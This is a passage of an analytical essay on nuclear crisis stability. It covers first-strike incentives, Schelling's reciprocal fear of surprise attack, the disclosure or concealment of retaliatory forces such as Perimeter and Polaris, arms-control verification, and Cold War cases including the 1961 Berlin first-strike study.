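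Fears compound if people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened. The burglar sees the householder's hand shaking and grows nervous himself, which frightens the householder further. Schelling thought something similar could happen in a government that decides by vote. Its members would be willing to attack at different levels of danger, so more of them would vote to attack as the danger rose.

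They can also compound between two calculating governments with imperfect warning systems. Each has to decide how much evidence to require before treating a radar signal as an attack. If it requires less, it will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. A government that grows more afraid will tend to require less evidence. Its rival then faces a greater danger of a mistaken attack, so it has a reason to require less evidence too.

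Schelling showed that this process may level off or keep growing, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each government raises its own false-alarm risk by half a percentage point for every point the other's rises. If one government's risk first rises by 1 point, its total increase eventually reaches about 1.3 points, and its rival's reaches about 0.7. If each government instead raised its risk by more than one point for every point the other's rose, both risks would keep growing until one side preferred to attack.

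Survivable forces weaken this process, because a government that could still retaliate after missing an attack has less reason to lower its standard of evidence. An agreement to react less quickly could also help both sides, but Schelling saw that it would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can't observe how much doubt a government will tolerate in an emergency.

Later game theorists also treated the rival's attack as a choice, not as a fixed risk. Suppose F is 20 and S is 100 for both sides. If each expects the other to wait, p is zero, and a side that strikes first loses 20 and gains nothing. If each expects the other to strike, both should strike. The first-strike advantage is the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) found four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first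 has an advantage. He concluded that the usual reasoning about crises put too much weight on that advantage.

Schelling's two countries avoid a spiral of fear partly because they have the same information. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, compared such a setting with one in which each side has different information about its situation. More weapons always helped to deter war when information was complete, but could make peace either easier or harder to maintain when the two sides' information differed.

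Chassang and Padró i Miquel explained this by separating the wish to take advantage of a peaceful rival from the fear that the rival will attack. More weapons on both sides make an attack on a peaceful rival less attractive, but they can also make it more dangerous to wait. That danger matters more when the two sides cannot be sure that they see the situation the same way. Under the simple rule, an arms buildup that raises F from 20 to 30 and S from 50 to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3. If F rose to 90 instead, with the same rise in S, the threshold would rise to 0.9. They also found that unequal strength can help to keep the peace when information differs.

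### What the arithmetic leaves out

In a crisis, a government would have to estimate p quickly from its warning system, and its estimate after an alarm should depend on how likely it already thought an attack was. Suppose that the system detects 90 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. If leaders thought beforehand that the chance of an attack was one in a thousand, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 8 percent. If they were already in a crisis and put the chance at one in twenty, the same alarm should raise it to about 83 percent. A government with a threshold of 0.2 would then strike, while one with a threshold of 0.9 would still wait. By raising the threshold, survivability leaves more room for error, although it does not make the alarm more accurate.

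Responding to an alarm can create new evidence of an attack. Schelling quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, describing how meteors on a radar screen might send Soviet bombers toward the United States. If American bombers did the same, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and conclude that the attack was real. A high state of alert is also hard to maintain because bombers have to land and crews have to sleep. A government that felt safe while its aircraft were in the air might therefore feel pressure to strike before they came down.

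Missile-exchange calculations also count a surviving missile as usable even if nobody can order its launch. Suppose 104 missiles survive, but the order to fire has only an even chance of reaching them. On average 52 would retaliate, but the attacker would face either all 104 or none. A desperate leader might accept that gamble but would not attack if 52 missiles were certain to strike back.

Leaders may not make the comparison at all. The research for the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) began with short stories about how a national leader might plausibly come to order a first strike. Most of the reasoning in these stories involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation. A leader might decide that total war was inevitable, that the enemy was almost certain to strike, or that going first offered the only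 chance of survival, however small. Davis also used psychological research to argue that people under stress may reject one option because of its worst possible result and choose another because of its best. A leader who did this would exaggerate the danger of waiting and underestimate the enemy's retaliation, and could then feel compelled to strike even if a sober estimate of p was well below the threshold.

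Military plans can encourage this mistake. A commander with orders to destroy a list of enemy missiles and headquarters may see a large advantage in going first, because many of those targets will be empty later. But going first may do almost nothing for national survival, since the country would be ruined either way. Davis therefore wanted planners to keep reminding leaders that even a first strike could not save the country. He saw grounds for optimism, because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical calculations and usually seek a range of advice. But he did not think anyone could rely on this in a nuclear crisis.

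The F/S rule covers only the motive for preemption. It compares striking now with the risk of attack during a limited period, and it assumes that peace has no disadvantages. A government with a preventive motive sees a disadvantage in peace even if it is sure that no attack is coming.

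## Why must the rival see survivability, and what can stay hidden?

A government deciding whether to strike first cannot know how many enemy weapons would survive, so it must estimate the number. F in the F/S rule is therefore the harm the attacker expects to suffer. Protection that the attacker does not know about does not change this estimate, however well it would work in a war.

Suppose S is 100 and a country has secretly put missiles on submarines, raising its enemy's true F from 20 to 90. The enemy's threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 if it knew about the submarines. Because it doesn't know, its threshold stays at 0.2, and if it strikes first, it will discover its mistake only when the country retaliates.

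If the enemy thinks there is an even chance that the submarines exist, its expected F is 55 and its threshold is 0.55. A country that has them therefore gains from publicized survivability, meaning survivability it deliberately lets rivals see or verify, while a country without them gains by keeping its enemy guessing. But if countries with secure forces usually show them, rivals will start to treat silence as a sign of weakness.

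### A retaliation system that Washington did not know about

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders and cut their communications. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes how it worked. In a crisis, the Soviet general staff would switch it on by sending part of the launch codes to a special radio station near Moscow. If the station detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the general staff, it could send a launch order to rockets up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and signal the missiles below to fire, without help from local crews.

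It is unclear how automatic the system was. Blair wrote that a small team had only to carry out certain mechanical procedures. But in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build Perimeter, said that the people in the bunker would decide whether to launch. Other former officials also disagreed, in interviews released in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). One general said the Soviet Union had stopped work on an automatic trigger because it was too dangerous, while several others said it had deployed one for use in crises.

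American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984, apparently without understanding what it was. The two missiles it tracked were fired 40 minutes apart and looked like a routine exercise. According to Blair, the first missile had relayed a launch order from space to the second, which then left its silo in Kazakhstan with no order from the ground.

Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew about Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of that period, said he had never heard of it, and neither had the lead Soviet arms negotiator then. By 1993, some American officials knew enough to confirm details for Blair. But if Reagan had asked in 1985 whether killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, his senior advisers could have given him a dangerously wrong answer.

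The Soviet military kept Perimeter secret partly because it feared that the United States would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and a former Soviet space official also told Thompson that the system was mainly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and an explosion. With Perimeter switched on, leaders who saw an ambiguous signal could wait to see whether anything exploded, because they could be confident of retaliation even if they died.

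Soviet leaders would have been equally patient whether or not Washington knew about the system, so that purpose doesn't explain why Moscow kept quiet. Yarynich himself later argued that Russia should publicize the system to deter future enemies.

The United States solved a similar problem more openly. From 1961 to 1990 it always kept an aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air to order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground. Thompson writes that the United States told the Soviet Union all about it. McNamara's public testimony in 1963, reported in Time, at least partly supports this. He told senators that airborne control posts would in future be able to launch each Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

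### What the Navy showed and what it hid

Submarines also depend on secrecy to survive, but the US Navy only had to hide their location. It could let the Soviet Union know how many Polaris submarines there were and that their missiles worked, because that information did not help anyone find them.

The *George Washington*, the first Polaris submarine, fired two missiles from underwater off Florida in July 1960 and began its first armed patrol that November. In May 1962 the *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris with a live nuclear warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. After that test, observers had evidence beyond the Navy's own claims that a submerged submarine could deliver a nuclear weapon.

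The government published the numbers as well. In March 1961, as Shapley recounts, President Kennedy announced a plan for 29 submarines with 464 missiles, which McNamara later raised to the full 41 submarines. In his 1962 Ann Arbor speech, McNamara spoke of the force's "specifically invulnerable nature" and said that the United States had committed five of the submarines to NATO. By the following year, Time reported nine submarines at sea with 144 missiles. The magazine put together its account of the arsenal from McNamara's testimony, earlier published facts and its own estimates, and Soviet analysts could have done the same.

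A Soviet planner could use such figures to calculate what an attack would leave. If 27 of the 41 submarines were at sea with 16 missiles each, they would carry 432 missiles. Even if the Soviet Union found and sank half of those submarines, about 216 missiles would remain. A Navy study that Shapley describes had concluded that 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack. The planner could calculate this without accepting McNamara's claim that the submarines were invulnerable.

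Official claims about land-based missiles were harder to check. McNamara told the senators in 1963 that a substantial part of the missile force would survive any conceivable Soviet first strike, and that no single Soviet missile could destroy more than two Minuteman silos. He had an incentive to sound confident, because he wanted them to approve a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But he also admitted uncertainties in the design of the silos, which nobody had fully tested against a nuclear explosion. Since this admission hurt his case, it made his testimony somewhat more believable.

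Letting a rival see a force helps only if the rival also thinks the force would survive an attack. According to the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, the Soviet military judged from satellite photographs that the American silos had relatively poor overhead protection and stood close to each other and to their control centers. It concluded that such exposed missiles must be for a first strike. The officials were recalling these judgments years later, and their memories may have been selective, but their account fits Wohlstetter's warning about the missiles in Europe.

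### Khrushchev's missiles and Gilpatric's reply

The Soviet Union showed that it could build very large rockets when it launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, but it had few long-range missiles ready to fire. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bragged to hide the shortage. In 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

American intelligence could not easily disprove such claims. The Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,200 long-range missiles by mid-1965, and Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger of a "missile gap." According to Shapley, analysts who studied the first satellite photographs in early 1961 were certain of only four operational Soviet missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, then reported that there were at most 50 to 100, and that Moscow was giving up on its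 main long-range missile because it worked so badly.

The public learned some of this almost by accident. In WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled telling reporters a few weeks after he took office that there was a missile gap, but in America's favor. He thought he was speaking off the record, but the story was in the newspapers that afternoon. Shapley's notes cite a more cautious version, in which he told the reporters that the evidence was inconclusive. That version is more plausible because Penkovsky's information came only after April.

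On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the administration used a speech by McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, to publicize the survivability of American forces. Gilpatric told business leaders in Virginia that the American forces left after a Soviet surprise attack could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union's entire undamaged force could do by striking first. He was also telling Moscow that Washington had seen through Khrushchev's claims.

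By the F/S rule, the speech should have raised Soviet leaders' threshold for striking first, because it gave them a higher estimate of the retaliation they would suffer. But it should also have given them more reason to fear an American first strike, because it showed them that the United States knew how weak their force was. Shapley writes that it seems not to have occurred to Kennedy's team that their buildup might provoke Soviet leaders, or humiliate them by revealing how inferior their forces were. A year later, the Soviet Union had missiles in Cuba, and one of several motives historians have proposed is the wish to make up for this exposed weakness.

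Khrushchev's bluff may have discouraged an attack for a few years, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles. Within a year of taking office, Kennedy and McNamara planned a force of about 1,900. They kept planning a large force even after the missile gap had disappeared, so the bluff was not the only cause. McNamara said in a White House meeting that 1,000 Minutemen was the fewest he could get past Congress.

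The Soviet Union was tempted to bluff because revealing its weakness was dangerous. In the same Ann Arbor speech, McNamara warned that a small, vulnerable nuclear force would invite a preemptive strike if an enemy thought its owner might use it independently. He meant European forces such as the French one, but the Soviet force of 1961 was also small and vulnerable. Boasting can hide this weakness for a while, but the only lasting solution is for a government to protect its weapons.

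### When a secret is worth revealing

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but the "clandestine capabilities" discussed in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) may stop working altogether. For example, a country that finds a flaw in its rival's missile software can exploit it only until the rival repairs it. The country can't deter anyone with an ability it keeps secret. If it merely claims to have the ability, the rival may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the ability, the rival may find a remedy.

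Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they have other ways to do the same job and doubt that the rival can counter it. A state with alternatives can do without the capability it reveals.

Their examples from the 1980s illustrate both tests. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States was developing Canopy Wing, a way to interfere with Soviet command systems. It kept the program secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defense communications to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other means of listening, and changing the communications system would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet Union.

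The value of revealing a secret capability also depends on timing. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long argued that doing so in a crisis often brings only a short delay, because the rival may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thought revealing a capability was more useful in a long peacetime competition, where it can influence what the rival builds. In the 1980s, for instance, American officials spoke more openly about finding Soviet submarines once they thought the Soviet Union would struggle to make the submarines quieter.

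A government can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. The United States let Moscow learn that its stealth aircraft could evade radar, but apparently fed it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends such partial disclosure, and adds that too much secrecy has a purely military drawback because crews cannot practice properly with a weapon that nobody may see. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests that partial disclosure may also lead a rival to waste money defending against a weapon it only half understands.

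Polaris easily passes Green and Long's two tests because the United States also had bombers and land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union could not quickly learn to find submarines just because it knew they existed. Perimeter was a harder case because it was meant for use when normal communications had failed, so it would have been difficult to replace, and its designers feared American countermeasures. But Moscow could have announced that it had a way to order retaliation after losing its leaders, while keeping secret where the radio stations were and how the codes worked. Washington might have dismissed the announcement as another bluff, so a test like the one in 1984, with an explanation, would have been more convincing.

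### Deterring with doubt

A country with a small arsenal may be unable to prove that it could retaliate, but it can still try to make an attacker unsure of destroying every weapon. If an attacker thinks it has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 12 percent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker also suspects that there are 20 more missiles it has not found, its chance of destroying the whole arsenal is lower still.

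China relied on this kind of doubt for decades. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China's deterrent depended on an attacker being unsure that a first strike would succeed. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), expected China to keep relying on retaliation and to make its force modestly larger and more sophisticated. They also found that China was leaving some ambiguity in its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

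This approach is cheap, but whether it works depends on how cautious the attacker is. A 10 percent chance that one missile survives would deter a leader who would accept no risk of losing a city, but it might not deter one who expects to be attacked anyway. The attacker's doubt also shrinks as its satellites and other sensors improve.

China has since shown more of its force. In September 2024 it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than forty years. A year later, at a military parade in Beijing, it displayed nuclear missiles for launch from land, submarines and aircraft. The parade showed that China wanted others to know it had all three, but it could not show how many missiles were ready or how hard the submarines were to find. China has also built about 300 new missile silos in its northern and western deserts, which outside researchers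 found in commercial satellite images in 2021. Anyone can count the silos, but an attacker that does not know which ones hold missiles may have to aim at all of them.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a country's rival is unsure whether it has dangerous weapons. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modeled a small power that can refuse inspections to keep a big power uncertain. This uncertainty can substitute for real weapons, so the small power has less reason to build any. The big power suffers from not knowing, but may still be better off if the result is fewer weapons. In *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder* (2017), Artyom Jelnov, Yair Tauman and Richard Zeckhauser studied how intelligence affects the contest between a country that may be building a bomb and an enemy that may attack it.

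Ambiguity is riskier when the rival's motive is preventive. An enemy considering preemption may hesitate if it suspects that it would face retaliation from hidden weapons, but a government that fears those weapons will become more dangerous may treat the same suspicion as a reason to attack. By 2003 Iraq no longer had the chemical and biological weapons that Washington accused it of hiding. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Saddam Hussein had left the matter in doubt partly to deter Iran. That doubt also helped the American and British governments justify a preventive war.

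### Making the forces countable

Governments that distrust each other's claims can agree on ways to check them. Satellites made checking much easier because they could photograph missile silos, submarine yards and bomber bases without permission. In the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other monitoring systems. They also promised not to deliberately conceal anything in ways that would stop those systems from being used to check the agreed limits.

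Submarines and mobile missiles could still survive by concealment under this ban, because the treaties made weapons countable without making them easy to target. A submarine takes years to build and regularly returns to port, so a satellite can count it and its launch tubes there. Neither side had to say where its submarines went on patrol.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 handled mobile land missiles in a similar way. It normally confined them to small areas around their bases. Either government could ask the other to open the shelter roofs at some of these bases and display the launchers for satellites to photograph. But in a crisis, each could disperse its missiles over a much larger area.

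New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads by the treaty's counting rules. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year to check, among other things, how many warheads a chosen missile carried. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when, for example, they moved a missile between bases or took one out of service. Each side learned things that satellites usually can't see, while submarine patrols stayed secret.

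Most of these checks stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections were suspended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits, and the United States then withheld its own data and notifications. The two governments had already used the one five-year extension the treaty allowed, so it expired on 5 February 2026. A few months earlier, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but this would not have brought back inspections.

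When New START ended, its limits, inspections and ban on concealment lost their legal force. Each country can still use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines in port. A separate 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to warn each other before they launch long-range ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to follow it. Each country can therefore still see that the other has a large submarine force, which is the most important evidence of its ability to retaliate. It is much harder to tell how many warheads the other has put on each missile, and so how much damage those missiles could do in a first strike.

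## Did visible survivability reduce the temptation to strike?

The best evidence for Schelling's argument would be records showing that a government considered a first strike while its rival's force was vulnerable, then dropped the idea and gave the force's new safety as the reason. To show that publicity mattered too, historians would need evidence that the government learned of this safety from something the rival had revealed. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is much weaker evidence, because there would also have been no war if governments had never wanted to attack.

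American records come closest to showing whether visible survivability reduced the temptation to strike. The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons until the mid-1960s, so it had more opportunity to strike first than the Soviet Union did, and it has declassified far more of its planning.

### Talk of preventive war after 1945

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use their lead before it disappeared. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace. The White House disowned him. Soon afterward the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

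The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Wasting Asset*, found that senior US officials also considered preventive war. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the most favorable moment. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, raised the possibility of deliberately provoking a war. By the end of 1954, however, Eisenhower had approved a policy that rejected preventive war.

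The survivability of Soviet nuclear forces explains little of this decision. American officials had already argued against preventive war in NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, partly because they found it repugnant. They also doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet Union surrender. The retaliation they feared most was a conventional invasion by the Soviet army, which they expected could occupy most of Europe even after the bombing.

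Soviet nuclear forces still had trouble reaching the United States. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) includes an American estimate from November 1954 of what about 1,000 Soviet bombers could do in 1957. Their crews would have had to fly one-way missions, and in the worst case they would have killed 9.6 million people in industrial areas. The analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would order such an attack to preempt an American one.

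Eisenhower's policy ruled out preventive war before the Soviet Union had a secure force, but it left room for preemption, and the military kept planning for it. In a 1958 briefing, Colonel Brian Gunderson, an Air Force planner, explained that the policy did not require the United States to absorb a surprise attack before launching its bombers.

### The Berlin study of 1961

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany that NATO could not defend with conventional forces alone. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, considered what Kennedy might do if Soviet troops defeated an allied force on its way to the city. The American nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, offered only a massive attack on Soviet and Chinese bases and cities. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Kaysen reported that in the first 72 hours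 alone, the forces on alert were expected to kill 37 percent of the Soviet population, and the full force 54 percent.

Working with Henry Rowen of the Defense Department, Kaysen sketched a much smaller first strike. It had 88 aiming points:

- 46 home bases for medium and heavy bombers
- 26 bases through which those bombers could pass on their way to the United States
- 16 points at no more than eight long-range missile sites

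The first wave would hit 62 points, made up of the home bases and the missile sites. Since 21 of these lay close to another target, 41 bombers could cover all 62, with no more than 15 minutes between the first bomb and the last. Kaysen allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, so 55 would enter Soviet airspace, flying low and from many directions to avoid radar. He estimated that the first wave would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000.

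The plan depended on the weakness of the Soviet force. All the targets were unprotected, and Soviet air defenses were almost useless against low-flying aircraft. Kaysen believed the raid had a fair chance of substantial success, but he admitted that he might have missed some missile sites, and that some bombers might already be in the air or some submarines at sea. The United States had located only four of the eight missile sites well enough to attack them. American losses would depend on how many Soviet weapons survived and where Soviet leaders sent them.

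Kaysen also noted that if a false alarm sent American bombers toward the Soviet Union and they turned back at the last moment, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. He worried that officials who knew this would be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false.

In *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Burr (2001) summarizes research showing that Kennedy and some of his senior officials briefly considered a limited first strike of this kind if the Berlin crisis turned violent. The crisis eased that autumn without fighting, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to order one.

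The study supports half of Schelling's argument, because a weak Soviet force made a first strike look feasible to serious people. But Kaysen was mainly looking for a better option than SIOP-62 in case the United States was losing in Germany, rather than responding to a fear that the Soviet Union was about to attack. In Ellsberg's formula, the prospect of such a defeat raises N, the harm from not striking, which lowers the threshold for a first strike.

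### Kennedy's "nuclear stalemate"

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small and very secret group under the National Security Council, estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to the United States and the Soviet Union. Its summaries, published by the National Security Archive, show how its judgment changed.

| Report | Imagined war | American deaths | Judgment |
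|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million | The balance of strength would favor the United States |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, with American forces on alert | 60 million within a year | The Soviet Union would suffer more |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in late 1963 | 48 to 71 million | The damage would almost defy assessment |
| 1962 | Preemption by either side in 1965 | Millions | The net balance would favor the United States in both cases |
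| 1963 | Preemption by either side in each year from 1964 to 1968 | For 1964, 93 million if the Soviet Union struck first and 63 million if the United States did | Neither side could avoid very severe damage |

Kennedy heard the 1961 report on 20 July, during the Berlin crisis. The report's summary, published after 1994, is about a Soviet surprise attack and the American response. The American Prospect (1994) had argued that the briefing presented plans for an American first strike, which some Air Force and CIA leaders thought might succeed in late 1963. The National Security Archive concluded that the magazine had mistaken an analysis for a war plan.

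The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Report* (1963) compared hypothetical wars started by the United States with wars started by the Soviet Union, in July of each year from 1964 to 1968. Both sides had several days to bring their forces to high alert, and the side attacked did not fire its missiles until an enemy weapon had exploded on its territory. The report also assumed that the United States knew the location of at least 90 percent of the Soviet long-range missile sites, and that the Soviet Union would attack American cities from the start.

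In a hypothetical 1964 war, 409 Soviet weapons would have reached the United States if the Soviet Union struck first, and 108 if the United States did. Striking first would have reduced the number of weapons that reached the United States by 74 percent but American deaths by only 32 percent, because the Soviet Union would have aimed most of its surviving weapons at cities.

Measured in deaths, F is 63 million and S is 93 million for the United States, so its threshold for striking first is about 0.68. The Soviet Union would have lost roughly 140 million people whoever began the war, so its threshold was close to 1. By this measure, Soviet leaders had almost nothing to gain from preemption. American leaders could have saved some 30 million people by striking first if they were sure war was coming, but a third of the population would still have died.

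The subcommittee also tested whether a much stronger American force could change the result. It assumed that in 1968 the United States could destroy 98 percent or more of the Soviet missiles it had located, and that only 5 percent of the weapons carried by Soviet aircraft would reach their targets. It also assumed missile defenses for 23 cities and blast shelters for 34 million people. Even in this scenario, 106 Soviet weapons got through and killed 51 million Americans. They came from submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles, including some that the United States could not locate precisely.

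Kennedy discussed the report with his advisers on 12 September 1963 and concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that preemption no longer offered an advantage. The subcommittee's director, General Leon Johnson, said that nuclear war was impossible if rational men were in control. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was less confident, because he thought that if both sides believed this, one might be tempted to push the other too far. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, the meeting showed a consensus at the highest level that an American preemptive strike would be futile.

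This is the strongest evidence that the ability to retaliate reduced interest in striking first, because the people who could have ordered an attack considered one and gave the expected losses as the reason against it. But an improvement in the Soviet force probably did not change their minds. A year earlier, the subcommittee had judged that the United States would come out ahead after preemption by either side, and the Soviet force did not become safe in twelve months. The subcommittee's question had changed, because Kennedy had instructed it to emphasize the damage to the United States for 1963. The reports of the 1950s had already predicted about 50 million American deaths or more, but they compared the two countries' strength after the war.

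Some of Kennedy's advisers had also turned against a first strike before the briefing. In 1961 McNamara rejected the aim of a full first-strike capability because it was infeasible and would intensify the arms race. In February 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that military planners who thought America could win by losing 30 million people while killing 100 million Russians were living in "a total dreamland."

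Military planning changed less than the views of political leaders. The American war plan kept a preemptive option in case the government received warning that a Soviet attack was coming. The subcommittee responded to its findings by asking for new offensive and defensive weapons. It thought an effective nationwide missile defense would change the outcome of a nuclear war more than any other development. A rival's survivable force can therefore discourage a first strike while encouraging spending on ways to make one succeed.

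### What Soviet leaders feared

Soviet and American leaders each feared a first strike by the other. According to the National Security Archive (2018), some Soviet officers wanted the ability to preempt, but leaders including Alexei Kosygin rejected it. Many officers would have preferred to strike first on purely military grounds but doubted that it could succeed, so they prepared to launch their missiles on warning of an attack or to retaliate after one.

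General Nikolai Talensky of the Soviet General Staff made an argument close to Wohlstetter's in a Moscow magazine during the Khrushchev years. According to Time, he wrote that a surprise attack had advantages but that the victim could still retaliate, and that a nuclear war would kill at least 500 to 600 million people. The Soviet government allowed the article into print, so it may have been meant partly for foreign readers.

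In interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, a former Soviet officer recalled a 1972 exercise in which Soviet leaders heard that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and leave their armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. His hand shook, and he repeatedly asked the defense minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

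The story makes it hard to imagine Brezhnev calmly choosing nuclear war, but the estimate that frightened him was of an American first strike, not American retaliation. Historians still lack a Soviet equivalent of the September 1963 meeting. In another collection of Soviet bloc documents, the National Security Archive asked whether any record exists of top Soviet officials arguing that they had deterred the Americans, or expressing doubts about using nuclear weapons first. Without such records, historians cannot tell how much the safety of American submarines influenced Soviet decisions.

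### The Soviet threats against China in 1969

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967. By 1969 it had a small number of bombs, and some bombers and medium-range missiles that could reach parts of the Soviet Union. It could not be sure that any of them would survive a Soviet attack.

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border, and they fought again in Central Asia that August. Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, then asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. In September a Soviet journalist with connections to the secret police hinted in a London newspaper that such an attack was possible.

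These threats partly fit Schelling's argument. China's small, exposed force made a disarming attack conceivable, and it did not stop Soviet officials from discussing one openly. But Moscow had motives besides preemption. It wanted China to negotiate over the border, and it had a preventive reason to attack, since the Chinese force would grow.

Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, favored a massive nuclear attack on China. He wrote that another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, objected that a few bombs could not destroy such a large country and that the Soviet Union would be drawn into an endless war. If this account is right, China's size and population protected it at least as much as its nuclear weapons did. But Shevchenko was not one of the decision-makers.

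In mid-October, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared an attack, and border talks began there on 20 October. The immediate danger then declined, although China's nuclear force was still small and vulnerable. The force became more survivable only later, so survivability cannot explain the decline. Diplomacy and Soviet doubts about what would follow an attack are better explanations.

### Do wars begin in politics?

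Gavin argues that the strategists exaggerated the danger that weapons alone could cause a war. They were thinking of Pearl Harbor and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, which they saw as sudden attacks, and of 1914, when they believed military timetables had forced governments into war. Gavin replies that Japan attacked after a long dispute in which the United States had made demands that both governments knew were likely to lead to war. Signs that Germany would invade the Soviet Union had also been visible for months, and most historians now think political decisions mattered more than timetables in 1914. He concludes that attacks without warning or a political dispute are extremely rare, and that there is little historical evidence for the kind of war that secure forces are supposed to prevent.

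Defenders of Schelling can accept most of this. Crisis stability matters only once a dispute has begun, so they do not need to believe that exposed bombers cause wars between countries with no quarrel. The dispute over Berlin led Kaysen to consider a first strike and made officials want the option. They thought it might work because of the condition of the Soviet force.

Gavin's objection still weakens any claim that secure forces were the main reason for the long peace. If Washington and Moscow rarely came close to war, secure forces had few chances to prevent one. The danger over Berlin and the Chinese border declined largely for political reasons, before either threatened country had greatly improved its nuclear force.

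Gavin also points out that Schelling did not rely on stability alone. In a memorandum that Kennedy read in July 1961, Schelling proposed that if nuclear weapons were used in a conflict over Berlin, the United States should use them to frighten Soviet leaders into bargaining, not to win a battle. Paul Nitze, then a senior defense official, later objected that such an exchange would escalate until one side decided to exploit the advantages of a first strike. Secure forces make it safer to wait, but Schelling's proposal would have used the fear of losing control to pressure Soviet leaders.

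### Was one bomb already enough?

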